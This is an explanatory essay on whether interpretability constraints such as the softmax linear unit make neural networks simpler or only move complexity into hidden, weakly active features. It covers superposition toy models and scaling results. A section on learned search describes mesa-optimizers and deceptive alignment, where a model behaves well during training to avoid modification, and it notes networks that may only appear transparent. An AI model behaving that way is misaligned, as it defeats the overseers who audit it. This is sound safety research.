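# Whether interpretability constraints on neural networks remove hidden complexity or move it elsewhere

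## Readable networks and the concern about hidden search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure and the overall layout, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and these are hard to work out from the values. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do so. Most of its researchers study finished networks, but some change the architecture or the loss (the error score that training lowers) beforehand to make the network's parts easier to understand. Such a change is an interpretability constraint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat these constraints as a distinct family of methods. The family includes networks trained with sparse features,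 sparse weights or sparse attention, where "sparse" means that most of the values are zero.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced one formula in a series of language models with another. Raters who did not know which model a neuron came from could quickly find a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in most of the altered models, compared with about 35% in ordinary ones. The altered models predicted text about as well. But the researchers suspected that the new formula had hidden other features in activations too small for a reader to notice, so someone who looked only at the neurons could get "a false sense that one understands all the features". It is therefore unclear whether the change made the network simpler or moved complexity from one part to another, and the same doubt applies to many other attempts to make networks readable.

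### Neurons, features and directions

Each layer of a network multiplies a list of input numbers by its weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a fixed formula called the activation function. The weights are fixed after training, while the numbers each layer outputs, called activations, change with the input. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes little sense until one knows what its variables stand for. When the activation function acts on each number in a layer separately, each of those numbers is called a neuron.

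Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, and they contain the neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Transformers also use LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size. If every number going into LayerNorm were ten times smaller, the output would be the same, so a signal that looks negligible before this step can be strong after it.

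A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this assumption in detail. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In a well-known example from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

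A feature's direction need not coincide with a neuron. No coordinate of the residual stream is special, because one could rotate all its vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and get the same outputs. In an MLP layer, however, the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so it makes sense to ask what each one means. The answer is sometimes clear, as with a monosemantic neuron, which responds to one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features; the standard example, from an image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

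Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. When two overlapping features are active together, they interfere, so reading one picks up a little of the other. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference is rare, and the benefit of storing more features may outweigh it.

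*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation to distinguish superposition from polysemantic neurons, which are easy to confuse. Suppose French text raises two neurons equally, while legal text raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, but the two feature directions are at right angles and do not interfere. A constraint that makes each neuron respond to only one feature therefore rotates the features without reducing superposition, because there was none.

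Researchers disagree about how messy ordinary networks are. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one large language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These results are compatible, since every neuron could be readable even if larger models require reading more of them. If Cammarata is right,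 constraints can improve the readability of single neurons less than their designers believed in 2022.

The main alternative to a constraint is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction matches one feature. The sum is only an approximation. Constraints seemed more promising because they change the original network, which an SAE leaves as it was.

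### Learned search

Part of the interest in readable networks comes from a worry that training might produce networks that run searches of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"). The process inside it that generates options and selects among them by some criterion is a learned search.

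This definition concerns what happens inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, two networks could give identical answers on every test even if one applied many rules of thumb and the other compared candidate plans, so their answers would not show which one was searching.

Why would training build a search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the world contains N kinds of situation and each needs its own policy. Training has P units of optimization to spend. It can use them to tune responses directly, in which case it must divide them among all N situations, or it can spend f(x) of them on a general ability to do x units of search whenever a situation comes up. The optimization that reaches each situation is then

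(P − f(x)) / N + x.

One more unit of search adds a full unit of optimization in each of N situations, while the training it displaces would have been spread across all N, so each situation loses only 1/N of it. The extra search is therefore worthwhile whenever it displaces fewer than N units of training. If it displaces 50 units, it is worthwhile in a world of a thousand situations but not in a world of ten. The model rests on assumptions that its inventors call questionable, and in 2019 they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day.

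The danger is that a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the intended one. Training selects networks for their outputs, so the objective only has to produce good outputs on the training data. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, but they lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. A worse case, deceptive alignment, is also conceivable. A mesa-optimizer with a long-term objective and some model of its own training would best serve that objective by producing the outputs that training rewards until the threat of modification had passed. Its good behaviour in tests would then be very weak evidence about its objective.

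If the property is internal, checking for it requires looking inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues discuss selecting networks partly by their inner workings, and conclude that the transparency methods of the time were too weak for this. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger gives his interpretation of how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought better methods could help. Developers could audit a network before releasing it and discard it if it had learned something dangerous. They could design systems deliberately, understanding why they work. They could also score a network during training on how it reaches its answers, which would reward it for being transparent.

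Taken to its limit, this suggests that a learned search could not go unnoticed in a network if people could read every part of it. That condition may be hard to verify, since the same post warns that rewarding transparency could yield a network that only looks transparent. However, the 2019 paper lists sparse connections among the design choices that favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very compact way of producing complicated behaviour. Some interpretability constraints might therefore make a mesa-optimizer slightly more likely, while making it easier to see. The paper gives no experiment to test this hypothesis.

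### Removal, relocation and payment

When a constraint makes part of a network easier to read, one of three things may have happened to the complexity that was there.

An interpretability constraint removes hidden complexity when that complexity no longer exists anywhere in the network. For example, a network might add two numbers from 0 to 99 by memorising the sums of all 10,000 pairs. If training with a penalty on nonzero weights replaces this table with the ordinary procedure of adding digits and carrying, the network no longer stores the memorised sums, and its answers are as good as before.

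Relocation means that the complexity moves to a less visible place. For example, a neuron might respond to both French text and chess notation, then only to French after the activation function is changed. A reader would call this a success. But the network could still continue chess games as well as before if the chess feature were now spread across forty other neurons, too weak in any one of them to notice, and a later layer added up their signals.

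A constraint can also make the complexity visible while requiring more neurons, more computing or more errors. The designers of the French-and-chess network could double the number of neurons so that chess gets its own. Everything would then be visible, but the network would need more computing to run. They could also keep the network small and accept that it becomes bad at chess. In that case the network loses an ability, so the complexity hasn't been removed in the sense used here, although it looks that way. The adding network kept its ability and needed less machinery for it.

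A real constraint can remove some hidden complexity and move some elsewhere. The difference is easy to miss in practice, as research on "unlearning" shows. Unlearning methods retrain a model so that it fails questions on some hazardous subject. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models retrained this way on cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though this was not apparent from the models' low test scores.

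### What would count as relocation

To show convincingly that an interpretability constraint moved complexity rather than removed it, a study needs evidence that the constrained part became clearer, that the network kept its performance, and that the features missing from that part now act from elsewhere.

Clarity is hard to measure. The raters in the 2022 experiment saw only text on which a neuron fired strongly, and Elhage and colleagues later grew pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that responds to one concept when it fires strongly can respond to a mix of concepts when it fires less strongly. Interpretability methods also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning demonstration in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It points out that several popular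 methods, including SAEs, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A claim that some part became clearer, or that a feature was found in a new place, therefore needs a comparison with both a random network and an unconstrained one, using the same method.

A drop in performance would suggest that the network makes more errors because it lacks a feature it needs. An average score could miss this. If chess makes up a tiny share of the training text, a network could lose its ability to play chess entirely and the average would hardly change. The test therefore has to cover the ability that depends on the missing feature.

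The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Researchers can fairly easily train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect chess somewhere in the activations. Shi and colleagues stress that this supports only a weak claim, since information can be present without the network using it. To support a strong claim, researchers would need to delete the faint pattern across the forty neurons and see whether the chess predictions fail while the French ones survive, then delete a random pattern of the same size for comparison. They would also look for the pattern in a twin network trained without the constraint. If it is equally strong there, the constraint did not move the feature.

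All this is feasible for chess because the experimenter knows what went missing. Nobody knows that for a learned search, because there is no earlier, readable copy to compare it against and no agreed description of what its parts would look like.

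## Why networks store several features in the same neurons

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to see how the model stores them. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by using synthetic data. They trained very small networks on lists of numbers in which each number was, by definition, the strength of one feature, then checked the weights to see whether and how the networks stored each feature.

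### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers. Each number is zero with some fixed probability, which means that the feature is absent, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild the original. It uses one table of weights, W, for both steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional space of h. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads h along those same directions. The bias b adds one adjustable number to each output, and ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the average of

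Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much errors on feature i count. In a real network, importance would correspond to how much a feature improves the predictions.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is |W_i|²x_i, plus an interference term (W_i · W_j)x_j for every other feature j. The interference vanishes if all the feature directions are at right angles, but m dimensions have room for only m such directions. Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, storing more can be worthwhile because the ReLU removes negative interference. If other features push the output of an absent feature below zero, the ReLU sets it back to zero, the correct value. A negative bias can do the same for small positive interference, although it also weakens the true signals.

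A network can drop a feature, give it its own dimension, or store it in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

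### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, in which a network has one dimension for two features, is simple enough to calculate by hand. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. Feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has importance I ≤ 1.

Suppose the network gives the dimension to feature 1. It rebuilds that feature perfectly, and its best guess for feature 2 is the mean, p/2. The expected squared error of this guess is the variance of feature 2, so the loss is

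I(p/3 − p²/4).

Alternatively, the features can point in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, they partly cancel. With values of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2. The error on each feature always equals the smaller of the two values, and the square of the smaller value averages 1/6. Since both features are present with probability p², the loss is

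(1 + I)p²/6.

Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is about 0.57 if the features are equally important, and 0.16 if feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1.

| Probability p | Loss from dropping feature 2 (I = 1) | Loss from sharing (I = 1) | Loss from dropping feature 2 (I = 0.1) | Loss from sharing (I = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.0104 | 0.0458 |
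| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

The loss from dropping a rare feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p². At p = 0.01 and equal importance, dropping feature 2 adds about a hundred times as much loss as sharing. Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence. A language model may have information about such a person even though their name makes up less than one in a million tokens.

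All this depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues analyse a version in which features are either on or off, and show that the best linear readout of two opposite features leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores and can recover.

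A third arrangement is also possible. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the model without a bias. If both features are important and usually present, the best weights for the two features can point the same way, so the network doesn't distinguish them and outputs a blend of both for each.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

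C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others, and they set it to 0 for a dropped feature. In the example with opposite directions, W₁ · W₁ is 1 and W₁ · W₂ is −1, so C₁ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and feature 2 also gets 1/2. If feature 1 has the dimension to itself, the capacities are 1 and 0. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 2/5.

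The capacities of the features in a layer cannot add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions, so the features compete for capacity. If each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the previous one, the loss is lowest when a little more capacity would help all the partly stored features equally. A feature gets a capacity of exactly 1, a full dimension, if it is so important that more capacity would still help it more than it would help those features, and it gets 0 if even the first small amount would help it less. If each increase instead helps more than the previous one, splitting a dimension is inefficient and every feature gets 0 or 1.

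Scherlis and colleagues worked out which case applies in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The answer depends on kurtosis, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Sharing can help if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, but not otherwise. For a feature that is present with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1, kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing can help when p is below 0.6. This threshold may differ from the one in the worked example because their network has to compute a weighted sum of squares instead of reconstructing its input. In both models, sharing is more likely to help when features are rare.

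### Abrupt and gradual changes

In the worked example with equal importance, the two loss formulas cross at p = 4/7, where the better choice of weights jumps directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of jump when they trained networks with different levels of rarity and importance, and they compare it to a phase change such as melting. Larger toy models also changed in steps. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks stored close to two features per dimension over a wide range of rarity, because storing features in opposite pairs works so well. These results gave the researchers some hope, because if superposition is a phase, there should be conditions under which a network has none, though perhaps with serious drawbacks.

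Networks change more gradually with width when there are very many features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Narrow networks stored each feature either well or hardly at all, even though the features were interchangeable. As the researchers widened the network, the fraction of features stored well rose continuously to 100%.

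The width needed to store every feature grew roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present at once. With these numbers the formula gives about 265, up to a constant factor, far below 10,000. Even the networks that left features out stored more features than they had dimensions. A network can thus lack room for some features while already in superposition, and making it somewhat wider may let it store more features without giving any of them its own dimension.

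### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

The coordinates of h are not neurons, because no activation function acts on them. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing neurons between features.

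When the features were always present, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and when each feature was present 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron would seem to represent only one feature to raters who saw only its strongest activations, as the raters in the 2022 experiment did.

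These networks compute with shared neurons, and Shi and colleagues explain that for some tasks this takes more width than storing features alone. Adding neurons relieves the shortage of neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that larger toy models had more monosemantic neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons can form by accident as well as from a shortage of dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, and calls it incidental polysemanticity.

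Features can come to share a neuron because of the network's random weights before training. For each feature, some neuron happens to respond slightly more than the rest, and training strengthens that response. If the training loss also penalizes activations, the feature's largest weight grows while the others shrink, until a single neuron represents the feature. Two unrelated features may start with the same leading neuron. If their weights have opposite signs, they can settle into the same [1, −1] arrangement as in the worked example, even though other neurons are unused.

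With n features and m neurons, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each pair has the same leading neuron with probability 1/m, and half of the pairs that share a leading neuron have opposite signs. For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons. With 4,096 neurons, sixteen times as many as there are features, about four would remain. The researchers' experiments in this range followed the formula.

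However, these experiments presented one feature at a time, so two features that shared a neuron never caused an error and training had no reason to separate them. Training would have a reason if the features sometimes appeared together. Unrelated features may appear together so rarely in real data that this makes little difference, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

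A constraint could remove incidental polysemanticity without raising the loss or moving features elsewhere, because the network gains nothing from it. But a penalty on activations, which designers might add to make neurons easier to interpret, helped produce it here.

### Superposition and model size

The toy models show that superposition can lower the loss of a small network trained on invented data. Scaling laws, the regular curves along which a model's loss falls as it grows, provide some evidence that superposition matters in real language models.

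Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, controlled the amount of superposition in a toy model through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights. With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. Its loss came from the features it left out, so how the loss fell with width depended on how frequent those features were. When they reversed the rule, pushing each feature's vector towards length 1, the network stored all the features and its loss was roughly inversely proportional to its width. This held for many distributions of feature frequencies, provided they were not too uneven. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss.

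If many directions spread evenly through m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. Interference adds this squared overlap to the loss, so doubling the width halves the loss from interference.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, with up to about 70 billion parameters (adjustable values). They found that the part of the loss that depends on size fell in proportion to width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The result is suggestive, but they treated each token as one feature and examined only the model's last matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions. As Shi and colleagues note, the study did not measure the intermediate layers, and a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism. A stronger test would vary the interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes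 as predicted.

In later experiments with toy networks, Guo and colleagues found that the loss fell as 1/m only once the network was wide enough to store every feature. Below that width, extra dimensions helped much less. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied training time instead of width. They trained a toy network that compressed 1,024 features into a narrower layer along fixed random directions. In the middle of training, its loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to time, regardless of how frequent or important the features were. Without the narrow layer, the network learned features one after another, and in one setting the loss fell only as time to the power −0.09. Mixing the features made the network learn them in parallel. The advantage was temporary because the layer's width eventually limited how low the loss could go.

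Widening a transformer also adds parameters quickly. Their number is roughly proportional to the depth multiplied by the square of the width, so doubling the width takes about four times as many. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models of 152 shapes and estimated that the best depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. By that estimate, a network with ten times as many parameters should be nearly three times as deep but less than twice as wide. Their models had at most 50 million parameters, so the figure may not hold for large ones. Still, it suggests that designers who want the lowest loss from a given number of parameters would not simply make the network wide enough for superposition to be unnecessary.

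### What happens when a constraint blocks sharing

An extension of the worked example shows what an interpretability constraint might do. A network has two separate dimensions, A and B, and three equally important features, each present 10% of the time. Features 1 and 2 share A in opposite directions, feature 3 alone uses B, and the loss is 0.0033. A designer then forbids features from sharing A. If the network drops feature 2, the loss rises more than ninefold, to 0.0308. If it instead moves feature 2 to B, opposite feature 3, the loss stays at 0.0033. A is then easy to read, but the network contains as much superposition as before.

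The constraint changed what A can hold without changing the data. Feature 2 is still rare and useful, so training still favours weights that carry it somewhere. Blocking superposition in one place therefore does not remove the pressure for it. Unless the designer adds width or accepts more errors, features should tend to appear where the constraint does not apply.

Elhage and colleagues constrained their toy models in two ways, and training got around only one of the constraints. When they penalised the size of the activations in h, superposition disappeared and the loss rose. The network had nowhere else to store the less important features, so they were lost. In another version, they applied a ReLU to h so that its coordinates became neurons. The task did not need this extra ReLU, and training worked around it. If the hidden layer had a bias, the network learned one large enough to keep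 the neurons positive, where a ReLU has no effect. Without a bias, but with enough features, it used the average of many features in place of the bias.

The prediction may fail in real networks because their parts do different jobs, whereas A and B in the example are interchangeable. Moving a feature from an MLP layer to an attention head might hurt performance more than losing the feature would, in which case training would drop it. The prediction also does not apply to neurons that are polysemantic by accident or because of a rotation, rather than for lack of space.

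## An activation function that made neurons readable and hid other features

Before they built their toy models, Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. In June 2022 they published the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function for MLP layers that favours one strongly active neuron over many weakly active ones. They hoped training would then give more features their own neurons. More neurons did become readable, but SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text, and the change that restored their performance may also have let features bypass the constraint.

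### Competition between neurons

Many transformers use an activation function called GELU, which roughly multiplies each number x by sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a factor between 0 and 1, near 1 for large positive numbers and near 0 for large negative ones, and it depends on one neuron's input at a time. SoLU uses the softmax instead:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax takes the exponential of every number in the layer and divides each result by their sum. The resulting factors add up to 1 across the layer, so a large input to one neuron shrinks the factors for the others. For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU gives about (2, 0, 2, 0). The input (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature represented by a single neuron thus keeps its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. A feature spread evenly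 over a thousand neurons would lose 99.9%.

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret. However, the SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. One would expect some loss if ordinary models use superposition to store extra features. Elhage and colleagues doubted that companies would accept this loss, since training the largest models already cost millions of dollars.

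### How LayerNorm restores weak signals

They then applied an extra LayerNorm to SoLU's output before multiplying it by the next matrix, and the loss in performance disappeared. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides the results by their standard deviation. (It also applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate, which the example below leaves out.) A vector with four coordinates then has length 2, however small it was before.

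The table follows three inputs through both steps: a feature with its own neuron, a feature spread over four neurons, and the two together.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, −0.002, 0.02, −0.002) | 4.89 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) | 2 |

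The spread-out feature starts half as strong as the other one, and after SoLU it is a sixth as strong. LayerNorm then makes the two equally strong and restores the spread-out feature's original values. It would not restore every pattern, since subtracting the average would turn (1, 1, 1, 1) into all zeros.

When both features are present, the spread-out one is almost lost. By itself it produces a difference of 2 between the second and third coordinates after LayerNorm, but next to the other feature the difference is only 0.01. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models likewise have two tiers of features, with neuron-aligned features dominating whenever they are present and the rest having a large effect only when no aligned feature is present. If most features are rare, the two kinds seldom occur together, and the second tier remains useful.

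The algebra makes the same point more generally. The softmax divides every coordinate by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any such common factor. Therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

Skipping SoLU's division would change the neuron values a person reads but not the input to the next matrix, so the rest of the network would behave identically. The exponential still matters because it makes an input of 4 count about 80 times as much as an input of 1, compared with less than 5 times under GELU. Training therefore still somewhat favors putting features on single neurons, which could explain how readable neurons and superposition can exist in the same layer.

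### Performance with LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models with the extra LayerNorm, ranging from one layer to 64, and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size. Results were also similar on most of seven other tests, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. A network that had lost rare facts might do badly on TriviaQA in particular, but one weak result out of seven is little evidence that the SoLU models had lost them.

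The ordinary models had no extra LayerNorm. If it would have improved them too, the comparison hides part of SoLU's cost.

### The blinded test

In the blinded test, for each of five model sizes, several of the researchers rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model. They typically saw 20 passages with the neuron's activations highlighted, and had one to two minutes to look for a pattern. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

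| Activation function | Extra LayerNorm | Readable neurons, 1 to 40 layers | Readable neurons, 64 layers | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | About 35% | 33% | Baseline |
| Ordinary | Yes | About halfway between 35% and 60% (16 layers only) | No test | No figure |
| SoLU | No | No blinded test | No test | Like a model 30–50% smaller |
| SoLU | Yes | About 60% | 42% | Like a model within 5% of the same size |

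Across the four smaller sizes, the gain of 25 percentage points is based on 240 neurons of each kind and is too large to attribute to chance. The gain at 64 layers is about five neurons out of 60, so it could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why SoLU helped the largest model less. Its neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters might not recognise in two minutes, but SoLU may also have less effect in deep networks.

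The result from the model with only LayerNorm suggests that competition between neurons accounts for only about half of the gain, though it is based on just 60 neurons.

The raters also disagreed about the ordinary models, where one found only about 20% of neurons readable and the other two found about 40%. The stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. All three examined activations after SoLU had shrunk any spread-out features but before the extra LayerNorm.

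The researchers also explored the SoLU models informally, and some of the neurons' apparent meanings were easy to check. In a one-layer model, the weights show almost directly how a neuron affects the predictions. One neuron fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its weights made more base64 text likelier and common English words less likely, as expected if the neuron represents base64.

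In larger models, many early neurons combined tokens into words or identified a word's language. Three neurons responded to "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer fired on numbers only when they counted people. Some neurons near the output turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps spell "stragglers". The team had previously made almost no progress in understanding the early MLP layers of ordinary models, despite considerable effort.

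### Evidence of hidden features

The readable neurons could still carry other features at low activation levels. To check, Elhage and colleagues collected examples across a range of activation levels and compared them before and after the extra LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed readable, many more examples did not fit the apparent meaning after LayerNorm, especially when the neuron was only slightly active.

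One of them then examined a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when the words describe body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The test covered only one neuron, and he was the only rater and knew which examples were which. The researchers acknowledged that this could have biased the result, but thought the effect too striking to dismiss.

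Even if the count is accurate, it does not show that the network uses these weak activations. When no neuron fires strongly, SoLU's output is small, and LayerNorm enlarges it whether it contains a useful feature or noise. Some increase in unrelated activations would therefore occur even if they carried no features. Only deleting them would show whether they do. The comparison also left out ordinary models, which might have the same weak activations.

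In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) searched a one-layer SoLU model for neurons with low activations whose removal after LayerNorm damaged the predictions unusually badly, and found no distinct group. They also looked for tokens where the MLP layer mattered but no single neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations there more than at random positions.

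These results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The team wrote the report quickly at a hackathon, warned that they had not checked the results carefully, and considered the question unresolved. Also, if a feature is spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, deleting any one of them may have no noticeable effect. Deleting the whole pattern would be a better test, but researchers would first have to find it.

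### Was SoLU still an improvement?

Elhage and colleagues thought the activation function was a net gain for interpretability because they now understood many more features than before. However, they suspected that the hidden features were essential to the models' performance and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary network.

This judgment is reasonable for finding out what kinds of features language models contain, because the base64 neuron is informative whatever else its layer contains. But for an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous feature, finding no neuron for it would prove little if the feature could be in the second tier.

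The researchers later doubted that neurons should be judged by their strongest activations, and concluded that this measure is probably a poor guide for building monosemantic models. Their doubts apply especially to designs that aim to make those activations clean. SoLU roughly does this by preserving large activations and shrinking the small ones that might reveal a second meaning. The gain from 35% to 60% therefore shows that more neurons have a recognisable main meaning, but it doesn't show that those neurons have only one meaning.

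*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, examined features across the full range of their activations. By then the researchers had given up on designing language models with only monosemantic neurons, because neurons in their experiments remained polysemantic even under extreme activation sparsity.

### Other explanations for the restored performance

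Elhage and colleagues saw the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and returned when LayerNorm could enlarge them again. However, they had added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects may also explain the recovery.

An earlier experiment shows that a LayerNorm in this position can help without SoLU. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) added it to GELU models along with three other changes. For models with about 125 million parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 16.37 with the original design, 15.88 with all four changes, and 16.14 with all except this LayerNorm. They attribute the benefit of their design mainly to more even training signals across layers.

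The benefit was small, though. A fall from 16.14 to 15.88 lowers the loss by about 0.016. In the SoLU study, a 5% difference in model size corresponded to a difference in loss of roughly 0.01, so the 30–50% that LayerNorm recovered corresponds to about 0.07 to 0.14, or four to nine times the 0.016 reduction. Easier training could explain the whole recovery only if SoLU models are much harder to train than GELU models, which is possible because SoLU can make a layer's entire output tiny.

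Multiplying SoLU's output by a fixed number in each layer, instead of adding LayerNorm, could help separate the two explanations. This would correct the overall scale without giving weak vectors an extra boost on particular tokens. The next matrix could learn the same multiplication anyway, so the change would affect only how easily the network trains. If performance recovered, hidden features would not be needed to explain the recovery.

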